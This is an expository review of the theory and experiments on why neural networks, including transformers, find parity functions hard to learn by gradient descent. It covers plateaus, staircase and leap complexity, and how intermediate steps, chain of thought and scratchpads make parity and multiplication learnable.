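Γ_f(θ) is the gradient of the loss averaged over all inputs with the labels f(x), and Γ_r(θ) is the same gradient when the labels are coin flips. If GAL is tiny, the first training step is almost the same as it would be on random labels. Unlike cross-predictability, which requires a family of targets, GAL requires only one target and a distribution of starting weights.

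A small value at the start does not by itself prevent learning later. The correlation loss makes the rest of the argument manageable, because its average gradient on coin-flip labels is exactly zero, so training on such labels is just a random walk driven by the added noise. Abbe and colleagues prove that if GAL is at most ε at the start and remains so when the weights wander by the amount of noise added in T steps, then the accuracy after T steps is at most

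1/2 + T√ε / (2τ)

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, they show that GAL is exponentially small in d for every parity over at least half of the bits, including the full parity. Accuracy then stays exponentially close to one half unless the number of steps or neurons is exponential in d.

Shoshani and Shamir reached a similar conclusion for any fixed parity above a minimal size. They also assume one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, uniformly random inputs, the correlation loss and full gradients with Gaussian noise added at each step. All starting weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the noise in each step has the same σ. If the network has n hidden neurons, d is at least 30 and the parity covers a set S of |S| bits with

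|S| ≥ 72 · max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}

then, for step size η, the correlation between the network's output and the parity after T steps is smaller in size than e^(−|S|/18), except with probability at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · e^(−|S|/18). Yet |S| + 1 hidden neurons can compute the parity exactly.

Because of its constants, the theorem applies only to large parities. With 2,000 input bits, 2,000 hidden neurons, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it covers parities over about 1,210 bits or more, although real training already fails at a few dozen. The logarithm is more informative than the constant 72, because it means that if the number of bits in the parity grows even slightly faster than log d, the required number of steps exceeds every polynomial in d.

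The proof concerns the function that is 1 when w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise, which appears in the gradient of a ReLU neuron. This function's squared correlation with a parity over S, averaged over Gaussian w, is less than 6e^(−|S|/4). Shoshani and Shamir show this by writing the square as an average over two independent inputs, x and y. The probability that w·x and w·y are both positive depends only on the angle between x and y, so it can be expanded in powers of x·y/d. Powers below |S| drop out because they involve too few bits to correlate with the parity, and the remaining terms are tiny. The gradient is therefore negligible for almost all weights, and noise dominates the updates. Because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, the weights are very unlikely to reach the rare regions where the gradient is large.

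Weights of exactly ±1 lie in those rare regions, so the two papers are consistent. For 200 bits and ±1 weights, the correlation between this threshold function and the full parity is about 0.028 in size. For Gaussian weights, the bound implies that its size is typically below 4 × 10⁻¹¹. In both papers, the full parity is hard to learn from a Gaussian start, and the ±1 result shows that this hardness depends on both the target and the starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that the correlation is exponentially small for any weights that are not close to a few specially structured vectors. That would fit the failure of weights drawn from {−2, −1, 1, 2}.

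Neither proof covers the usual way of training a network, which uses small batches and a different loss. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir's result covers only a single neuron. One ReLU neuron can reduce the squared error on an even-sized parity from 1 to 1 − 1/(8|S|²), but under noisy gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights, the error stays exponentially close to 1. For the hinge loss, Abbe and colleagues have numerical evidence from one neuron with up to 40 bits. As the number of bits grew, the gradient alignment fell much faster with Gaussian weights than with ±1 weights, and a few steps of training on random labels did not raise it.

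### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also fail to learn the full parity, although some choices of weights compute it. Theoretical work on transformers focuses on sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer for a given input. The full parity has the largest possible sensitivity, d, on every input. For the majority function, most long inputs have sensitivity 0, because one flip rarely changes whether 0s or 1s are more common.

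*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once the inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs of sensitivity 0. Parity has no such inputs, so the set of weights that compute it has zero volume. In the paper's experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and transformers learned majority reliably.

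Their theorem is about where training starts, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that parity is unlearnable, because gradient descent can sometimes reach a region of zero volume. They also require one setting of the weights to work for inputs of every length, with a fixed margin of confidence. By this standard, even copying the first bit of the input is unlearnable. The theorem therefore explains failure on ever longer inputs better than failure on strings of 50 bits.

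Hahn and Rofin (2024) had earlier shown in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that solutions for functions like parity are very sharp minima, where a slight change in the weights ruins the answer on long inputs. Gradient descent tends to settle in flatter minima. This helps explain why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones.

### A landscape without traps

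In September 2026, Furman and colleagues showed that parity can be hard to learn even when there are no bad local minima for training to get stuck in. A bad local minimum is a point where no small change of the weights lowers the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere.

They studied tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it. Each node's output is linear in each of its inputs separately, as in multiplication. A tree whose nodes all compute XOR gives the full parity. They proved that, for any target such a network can represent, every local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. Without that condition, there is still always a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the main theorems with the proof assistant Lean. The results concern the squared loss averaged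 over all inputs, and they do not extend to neural networks in general, some of which have bad local minima.

The obstacle for parity is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. At this point every entry of every node is 1/2, and the network gives equal weight to "odd" and "even" on all inputs. Furman and colleagues prove that, for n bits with n a power of two and at least 4, moving a small distance r from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1).

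The exponent arises for the same reason that the gradient carries no signal. Each of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree reads two bits, and at the saddle its output does not depend on them. The network's output cannot correlate with the parity until all of these nodes and the top node have changed, so the improvement is a product of at least n/2 + 1 small quantities. With 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻³³ times the constant. Training that gets near this point could stay there for an extremely long time, although the theorem does not establish how often training from a random start does so.

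## Parities over a few bits: long plateaus, sudden success and learning in stages

Ordinary networks fail on large parities, but they can learn a parity over a few bits, even when they have to find those bits among many irrelevant ones. Training typically shows no progress for a long time and then succeeds suddenly.

In the sparse parity problem, the label is the parity of an unknown subset of only k of the n bits. For n = 50, the number of candidate subsets is:

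| Relevant bits, k | Candidate subsets |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 230,300 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 |
| Any number | about 10¹⁵ |

Very few examples are enough to identify the subset. For k = 3, the chance that any wrong candidate fits 25 random examples is below one in a thousand. A computer can check all 19,600 candidates almost instantly. For learners that use only averages, the statistical query bounds imply that the work required is around nᵏ, which is feasible for small k but rises steeply with each extra relevant bit.

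### Training times and plateaus

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this problem. Some had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, with either ReLU or the kth power as the activation function. Others had only k hidden neurons, just enough to represent the parity. The researchers also trained single neurons with a zigzag or sine-shaped activation, networks that multiply k weighted sums together, and small transformers.

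The main experiments used 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They combined three loss functions, three distributions of starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs with the best of four step sizes reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. With large enough batches, nearly all runs did. The transformers and the smallest networks needed batches of at least 16, though, and the transformers also needed Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

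Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is the n^(O(k)) scaling that the statistical query bounds suggest for an efficient learner. But the exponent increased with n, so this scaling did not hold indefinitely.

In almost every setup, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose abruptly. The exceptions were wide networks with the kth-power activation, trained on large batches. Their error fell steadily from the start, so a plateau is not necessary for learning a parity.

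### How the relevant bits emerge

Barak and colleagues explain the success by a small difference in the gradient. Write the bits as ±1, and take a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, trained with the correlation loss. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the average over all inputs of

label × xᵢ × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

The product label × xᵢ is also a parity. It covers k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ already occurs in the label and cancels, and k + 1 bits if bit i is irrelevant. Each component of the gradient is therefore the correlation between the neuron's on/off state and one of these parities. The correlation of a function with a parity is called a Fourier coefficient, and the difference in size between the coefficients for k − 1 bits and those for k + 1 bits is the Fourier gap.

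This neuron is active when at least half of the bits are +1, so it computes a majority vote, for which exact formulas exist. With 51 bits, 4 of them relevant, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. In general, the relevant components shrink as n^(−(k−1)/2), and the irrelevant ones are smaller by a further factor of about n. A majority vote is uncorrelated with parities over an even number of bits, so for odd k the neurons need biases that shift their thresholds.

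A small batch gives only a very noisy estimate of these numbers, so each weight moves almost at random, but the relevant weights also drift slowly in a consistent direction. Over t steps, the drift grows in proportion to t, while the random movement grows only in proportion to √t. The drift exceeds the random movement after a number of steps proportional to n^(k−1), or very roughly a million single examples for 4 of 51 bits. This estimate is approximate because it treats the gradient as constant while the weights move.

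Barak and colleagues used a simplified network to explain why the accuracy doesn't rise along with the weights. The network splits the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. With exact gradients and the correlation loss, the weights on irrelevant bits never change, and each weight on a relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights.

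Suppose there are three blocks and all weights start at 1. The relevant weights stay equal, so each grows at a rate of v², where v is its current value. The solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A block's sum has the right sign for certain only if v outweighs the irrelevant bits. If each block has 100 of those, their sum typically has a size of about 10, which gives roughly these accuracies:

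| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

The relevant weights double in the first half of training, but accuracy hardly changes because it depends on a product of three small advantages. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the fraction of training spent with at least 49% error approaches 1 as the blocks get longer.

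For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the proof of success requires starting weights of ±1, an even k and batches of around nᵏ examples, which are large enough for a single training step to reveal the relevant bits. The experiments succeeded under much weaker conditions, including batches of one example and Gaussian starting weights. In exact calculations for 15 bits, random Gaussian or uniform weights often had a Fourier gap about as large as that of a majority vote, which may explain this success. The gap also grew during training in a neuron with a sine activation, which the theory does not explain.

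### Evidence against random search

In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that finished very early. This is evidence against the idea that the plateau and sudden jump come from a more or less random search for the right weights. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, so some runs should have finished very early. Runs that had the same starting weights but trained on different examples finished at similar times, so the length of the plateau depended mostly on the starting weights.

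Another test varied the network's width. If neurons searched independently, a thousand times as many should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. The experiment used 3 relevant bits among 30, 40 or 50, widths from 1 to 3 million neurons, and 1,000 runs for each setting. Beyond a certain width, training got no faster, although very slow runs became rarer.

The networks also don't seem to do anything like Gaussian elimination. A network with 100 hidden neurons still found the 3 relevant bits among 50 when 49% of the labels were wrong, although it needed many more steps. Errors at that rate make elimination useless, but they only shrink the average gradient, in this case to a fiftieth of its size.

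Progress during the plateau is visible inside the network. The simplest measure Barak and colleagues tracked is the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and clearly faster than it would from random movement alone. The researchers call such quantities hidden progress measures. These could help forecast a jump in ability, but here they already knew what the network had to find.

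These experiments used fresh examples at every step. When Barak and colleagues reused a limited training set, some networks first fit the training examples and became accurate on new inputs only much later. Researchers call this delay grokking, and it also occurs in modular addition. But in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learning a parity of 3 bits out of 20 reached 100% accuracy on new strings without any delay. They trained on about 300 or 2,000 strings and used the whole training set at every step.

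Changing the optimiser can also shorten the plateau. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, trained ReLU networks on parities over 2 of 400 bits, 3 of 100 and 4 of 50. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy stagnated for a long time. Their method splits the hidden layer's gradient into perpendicular components, which normally differ greatly in size, and rescales them all to the same size. With this method, accuracy rose after only a few passes through the data. The reason it works on parities is less certain, because their mathematical analysis covers a linear model rather than this task.

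### Staircase functions

Sparse parities are slow to learn because a network gets no reward for using only some of the relevant bits. Adding simpler terms to the target can change this. Compare these two functions of three ±1 bits:

f = x₁x₂x₃

g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The average of f is zero whatever the value of x₁, but the average of g is +1 when x₁ = +1 and −1 when x₁ = −1, so gradient descent can pick up x₁ immediately. Once a neuron depends on x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a clear gradient for its weight on x₂, and the last term then does the same for x₃. The function g is called a staircase, and its labels are whole numbers from −3 to 3, so each can carry more information than a parity's ±1 label.

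In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this with ten relevant bits among 30. They used a five-layer residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input. The network learned the ten-step staircase almost perfectly, and its correlations with x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on rose in that order during training. With the same settings, it learned nothing when the target was only the staircase's last term, the product of all ten bits.

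Their theorem covers a broader class of functions, in which every product of two or more bits is accompanied by a product of all but one of those bits. A network can learn such a function in polynomial time if the function has polynomially many terms of moderate size. The proof is for networks with quadratic activations that are trained one neuron at a time, layer by layer, which is not how people normally train networks.

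Layer-by-layer training works in that proof because each layer can improve the fit before later layers are trained. It fails for a single product of four bits in a network with quadratic activations, because the first layer's gradient is exactly zero when it is trained alone. But Barak and colleagues trained such networks by updating all layers together. With two hidden layers and up to 4 relevant bits among 10 to 30, all ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 steps. Lower layers can therefore learn something useful because of how later layers use it, even when there is no simpler term to learn first.

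### Leap complexity

Many functions fall between a full staircase and a single product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, describe them with a number called the leap. The target function can be written as a sum of products of bits, and the products can be arranged in different orders. Each order has a maximum number of bits that any one product adds to those in earlier products. The leap is the smallest such maximum over all orders.

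They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples needs about

n^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. For example:

| Target | Leap | Predicted steps | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 2 times as many |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 4 times as many |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 4 times as many |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 32 times as many |

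The third target should be far easier to learn than the fourth, even though it contains the fourth as one of its terms. The total computation has one more factor of n, because each step updates n weights per neuron.

The leap also predicts the shape of the loss curve. The network stays near a saddle point for a long time while it finds the next group of bits, and the loss then drops quickly as it fits the new term. In one experiment with 100 bits, the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. Those products add 4, 4 and 5 new bits. A network with 300 hidden neurons learned the terms in that order, in stages of roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, as predicted. For the three-step staircase g with 50 bits, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons found all the relevant bits in under 5,000 steps, with no plateau.

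### Where the theory applies

The conjecture concerns fully connected networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction, trained with the squared loss. The inputs are uniformly random bits or Gaussian numbers, and the target depends on a fixed number of them as n grows. Abbe and colleagues proved that training succeeds in a narrower setting, with Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer, and nested products that each add at least two new factors. Their theorem applies to a modified procedure that trains the two layers of weights separately and caps the size of the weights, though their experiments worked without these changes.

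For random bits, they proved a lower bound of about n^leap queries for learners that receive only correlations with the label, each slightly inexact. The bound matches the conjectured total computation but does not strictly apply to training on single examples. *The merged-staircase property* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for networks with one hidden layer to learn in a number of steps proportional to n.

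Some functions with a leap of 1 are exceptions because their coefficients have special values that prevent these networks from learning them. Randomly chosen coefficients have zero probability of taking such values, but a person writing down a neat formula could easily choose them.

The conjecture also does not apply when the number of relevant bits grows with n. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a sum of single bits with different coefficients plus one large parity over some of those bits. The leap is 1, and the network quickly learns from the single-bit terms which bits are relevant, but it must still compute a large parity of them, which may be hard. The full parity is another exception, because networks can learn it from ±1 starting weights however large its leap.

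Changing the training data can make the problem much easier. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 3/4, so its average is 1/2, and the label is x₁x₂x₃. The average of label × x₁ is the average of x₂x₃, which is 1/4. For an irrelevant bit, the average is 1/16. Each relevant bit can therefore be distinguished from the irrelevant ones by itself, which removes the main cause of the plateau. Abbe and colleagues note that parities over biased bits belong to a generalised class of staircase functions.

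Reusing examples should also help. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^max(leap/2, 1) examples are enough if training can use them repeatedly. For a parity over six bits, that would reduce the number needed from n⁵ to n³.

### Width, precision and time

A network needs only a handful of neurons to represent a sparse parity. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (October 2026), Singh, De Llanza and Buckley asked how large a network must be to discover one. To find the relevant bits, it needs either many different neurons or very precise gradients.

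In their model, the learner receives each component of the gradient with an error of up to τ. It cannot change its first-layer weights if all the components it receives are zero. They measure a network by its effective width R, which is roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all its neurons. A thousand neurons that compute nearly the same thing have an effective width close to 1. The effective width needed to discover a k-bit parity is, apart from constants and logarithms,

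R ≈ n^(k−1) · τ²

Halving the error therefore cuts the required width to a quarter. This formula uses a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. Without that simplification, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of n.

A construction in which each neuron reads only a pool of s bits shows where the trade-off comes from. The signal for a relevant bit is proportional to s^(−(k−1)/2), so smaller pools give stronger signals. But for each relevant bit, some pool must contain all the other relevant bits, and covering every possible set of them takes about (n/s)^(k−1) neurons. For k = 3, pools a fifth as large give a signal five times as strong but require about 25 times as many neurons.

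If training in effect averages the gradient over N fresh examples, τ² becomes about 1/N and the formula becomes N × R ≈ n^(k−1), so longer training can make up for low width. Singh and colleagues treat this as an approximation, since a network's weights actually change while the information accumulates. The formula depends on the number of distinct functions, not the number of neurons, so it need not conflict with the finding that very wide networks learn no faster.

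They tested the prediction on parities over 3 of n bits, with n equal to 5, 7, 9 or 11, adding up the effective width over all training steps. The total grew roughly as n², as predicted. However, these problems are very small. Even 11 bits allow only 165 candidate subsets, and n² increases less than fivefold over the whole range. In a further test with 10 bits, increasing the width kept speeding up the fit to the training examples, but beyond a certain width the network didn't become accurate on new inputs any sooner.

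### Multilayer perceptrons and transformers

Another study from the same month, *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, the standard fully connected networks. The target was a parity over half of the bits, which is not sparse, but the strings were short. At 16 bits there are 12,870 possible sets of 8 relevant bits, fewer than the 19,600 possible sets of 3 among 50.

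With 10,000 training steps and correct labels, the perceptron reliably learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from about ten times as many. The transformer also managed 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. On 18-bit strings its results were:

| Training examples | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
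| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Fresh at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With few examples the transformer memorised them, and with many it did not even fit the training data. The second failure was largely due to too little training. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples and a 20-bit parity from 240,000. Larger datasets still slowed it down on harder problems. At 22 bits, it fit 90.4% of 24,000 examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

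Paren attributes the slowdown to the greater diversity of the data. Lack of repetition can't be the whole reason, because the transformer also stayed at 50% on 12-bit strings with fresh examples, and 10,000 batches of 256 examples contain each of the 4,096 possible strings about 625 times. Chance imbalances in a fixed training set may matter more. In a set of 8,000 examples, a single bit typically has, by chance, a correlation of about 1% with the label. This imbalance stays the same from step to step, so gradient descent can build on it, whereas with fresh examples it averages out.

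Noisy labels changed the comparison between the transformer and the perceptron. Paren varied the share of correct labels from 60% to 100% and tested the networks against the true parity. Noise hurt the transformer relatively less, while the perceptron often memorised the wrong labels. Longer strings hurt the transformer more than the perceptron. On this evidence, perceptrons are better for larger parities with clean labels, and transformers are better for small parities with noisy labels.

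The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron, a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting, so the results do not isolate the effect of architecture. But its size makes its failures on clean labels more striking. With fresh examples, a perceptron with about 2,000 parameters reliably learned parities on strings of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled with 8-bit strings.

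## How intermediate steps make parity learnable

A parity that gradient descent cannot learn from final answers alone can become easy to learn when the labels also include partial answers, even though the function and the inputs stay the same.

### The running XOR

Suppose the target is the parity over positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 of a 6-bit string. One way to compute it is to keep a running result and XOR it with one relevant bit at a time. For the string 110101, this gives:

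| Step | Previous result | New bit | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 (position 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (position 3) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (position 4) | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 (position 6) | 1 |

Ordinary training gives the learner only the final result. If training provides all four results, each step becomes a small, separate problem, because each new result depends on at most two bits: the previous result and one input bit. The learner only has to find which of the six positions that input bit comes from.

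There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 relevant bits out of 50, but with running results there are only 50 candidates at each of the 25 steps, or 1,250 in total. Each step also has a strong signal. With bits written as ±1, the new result is the previous result times the new bit, so multiplying the two results gives back the new bit. This product has a correlation of 1 with the right position and 0 with every other. The network still has to learn to multiply the two results, but a parity of two bits is the easiest sparse parity to learn. The partial results help in the same way as the lower terms of a staircase function.

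### Sloping lines

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this idea on images. Each image was a 28 × 28 grid containing one straight line of random length, position and angle. Its label was +1 if the line sloped upwards and −1 if downwards. Each input consisted of k such images, and the target was the product of their labels, which gives the parity of the number of downward lines.

One image-recognition network scored each of the k images in a set separately, and a second network combined the scores. End-to-end training used only the label for the whole set. The alternative, which the researchers call decomposition, added a loss that compared each image's score with that image's own label.

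End-to-end training for 20,000 steps worked with one or two images but failed completely with three or more. With a label for each image, 2,500 steps were enough for every number of images tested, up to four.

The failure at k = 3 is surprising because there are no irrelevant images to rule out, and a parity of three clean bits is trivial to learn. Learning to read the images is the hard part, because the feedback about one image is in effect multiplied by the network's guesses about the others, which are barely better than chance at first. If those guesses correlate at 0.1 with the true slopes, the signal about each image falls to a tenth of its full strength for two images and a hundredth for three.

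Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound for an idealised version, in which each image is a list of d Gaussian numbers and its label is the sign of an unknown weighted sum:

Var ≤ G² · O(√(k · log d / d))ᵏ

As before, Var measures how much the gradient depends on the target. When d is large compared with k, the bound shrinks very quickly as images are added. In the real experiment, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training was extremely small once k reached 3. The paper attributes the failure to uninformative gradients, whereas earlier work on a similar experiment had blamed local minima.

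### Sensitivity and longer inputs

Intermediate steps help transformers for a further reason, which depends on a function's sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Averaged over all n-bit inputs, sensitivity is n for parity, roughly √n for majority, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

Transformers can represent parity, but this depends on the type of attention. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute parity for strings of every length if each attention head reads only one position. This limit does not apply to ordinary attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions.

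Averaging creates another difficulty, though. If attention is spread over n bits, flipping one changes the average by only about 1/n but reverses the parity. A transformer can amplify such small differences through layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. Hahn and Rofin prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that for parity, the average squared amplification must grow almost as fast as √n unless the weights grow instead.

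This need for amplification makes the solutions for parity fragile, which helps explain why solutions learned on short strings rarely work on longer ones. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while the fragility of those for majority hardly changed. The proofs cover transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string, and they describe the solutions rather than how training proceeds.

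Writing down the running parity removes the problem because each new result depends on only two earlier bits, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these results one by one, and its solutions were not very fragile even at about 300 bits. Recurrent networks, an older design, already work this way, reading one bit at a time and updating a running result in memory. They learn parity easily and extend it to longer strings.

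### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can store partial results in the text.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed how a one-layer transformer learns to write intermediate steps when computing the parity of k out of d bits. The steps form a tree. With eight relevant bits, the transformer first computes the parities of four pairs, then combines those into two results, and finally into one.

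The first case is teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier results at each step during training, instead of its own attempts. With somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient step is enough to learn any such parity. This works because, for the right pair of inputs to a step, the product of the two inputs and the step's label is +1 on every example and so averages 1, whereas for a wrong pair the average over N examples is only about 1/√N. With enough examples, the right pairs dominate the gradient, and the network learns to attend to them.

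The network's design makes parity much easier to learn. A fixed layer already turns the average of two signs into their product, and attention depends only on position, so training only has to find which positions to combine at each step.

Kim and Suzuki also prove that learning without the intermediate labels is hard when k grows in proportion to d. With exponentially many examples and gradients that contain tiny errors chosen in the worst possible way, no polynomial number of steps is enough. With polynomially many examples, the gap they prove is much smaller. For example, given about d^(11+ε) examples, training without intermediate labels needs at least about d^(ε/4) steps, compared with one step for teacher forcing.

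In their experiments, they trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. For a parity over 32 of the bits, the results were:

| Labels | Earlier results used in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The network's own | No progress |
| Every step | The network's own | Some steps improve, but the final answer does not |
| Every step | Correct ones | Learns the parity |
| Every step | The network's own, with a filter | Learns the parity level by level |

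The second version fails because errors accumulate, and the final answer is no better than chance until all the levels below it are correct. The filter blocks each level of the tree until the level before it gives informative results. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with this filter, extra unlabelled strings and rounded weights, log₂ k gradient steps are enough for k relevant bits, so 32 bits take five steps. This version still needs the correct label for every intermediate step.

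*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares how many examples a small transformer needs to learn parity with and without intermediate steps. The transformer can represent any parity over k of n bits, where k is smaller than n by a factor of between log⁴ n and log⁵ n. If training passes through the data only a fixed number of times, the transformer needs a number of examples exponential in k to beat guessing without intermediate steps, but about n examples, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough when the data includes the running XOR.

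Unlike the statistical query bounds, this lower bound applies to ordinary training on small batches, with no added noise. It assumes that the network has far fewer than nk weights, too few to store the information about the examples needed to identify the relevant bits. This assumption is severely restrictive, because nk is at most 120 in the paper's experiments, which use 30 bits with up to 4 relevant ones, and any practical transformer has far more weights than that.

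The experiments nevertheless showed the same pattern. At 30 bits, the number of examples needed without written steps grew exponentially with k. At 100 bits, a transformer with one layer and one attention head could not learn parities over 4 or more bits from 10 million examples. With written steps, it learned parities over 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to k. In a similar run with 40 bits, the network at each step attended mostly to the one relevant bit it needed.

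Repeating the data also helped. Without written steps, most transformers trained on the same 10,000 examples of a parity over 6 of 20 bits reached perfect accuracy on new strings within 1,000 passes. With written steps, five passes were enough. As in Paren's experiments, more data could make the results worse. A four-layer transformer without written steps learned this parity from 50,000 examples but failed with a million.

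### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed the globality degree, a general measure of when transformers need intermediate steps. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together give non-negligible information about the answer to a learner that also knows how many tokens of each kind the input contains. A parity over k of n bits has globality k if k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 of the bits reveal nothing. Writing out the running product gives each step a globality of 2.

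Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently do better than chance on a task exactly when the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove a narrower result about a version of their "cycle task", in which the network reads a list of links and must decide whether marked points lie on the same loop. In the basic version, there is either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n points, and any n − 1 links look the same in both cases. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this version for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps. The proof covers a related version with one or three loops and shows that gradient descent averaged over all inputs fails on it.

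Sensitivity better explains why the parity of a full string is hard for transformers. Globality doesn't explain the difficulty, because a task whose answer depends only on the number of 1s is easy by that measure.

Transformers learned both the parities and the cycle task when the training data included correct intermediate steps. Space to write such steps, called a scratchpad, is not enough by itself. Abbe and colleagues proved that their negative result for the cycle task still holds when a transformer has a scratchpad but gets no feedback on what it writes there, and they conjecture that the same is true of other tasks with high globality.

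Even then, a network can fail on problems that need more steps than those it was trained on. A transformer trained on cycle tasks that took 6 steps, for example, failed on ones that took 12. Abbe and colleagues addressed this with an "inductive scratchpad", in which the network computes each step from only the original question and the latest result. It therefore has to learn a single rule that it can apply any number of times. For parity, with random spaces between the bits, networks trained on up to 30 bits worked on up to 50 or 55, depending on the random start.

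### Long multiplication

Multiplication has a similar structure, because carries link the digits of the answer. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Each column of the long multiplication then has a total:

tₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The answer's digit in column k is the last digit of tₖ, and the carry is tₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For two four-digit numbers, the digit in column 3 depends on ten products of digits, four directly and six through the carry.

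Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the entire answers. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. A 12-layer transformer did no better. However, the researchers cite a 2-billion-parameter language model that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

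The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when researchers started with training data that included written working, then removed the working a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. The successful network's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer. A linear formula could estimate the column totals from this network's internal activity much better than from that of the network that had failed.

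This suggested a more direct remedy, so Bai and colleagues added a loss that trained two attention heads to predict the column total for each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%, although the network never wrote out intermediate steps. Like the separate labels for the sloping lines, the extra loss gives the network feedback on a quantity it needs but would not otherwise find. The researchers note that the loss is specific to multiplication.

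Later work shows that labels for the intermediate steps are not always necessary. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications without such labels. The model reached 1% accuracy when the data was written in the usual way and 89% when it had a space between every two digits. Two more runs with the spaces, from different random initializations, reached 80% and 78%.

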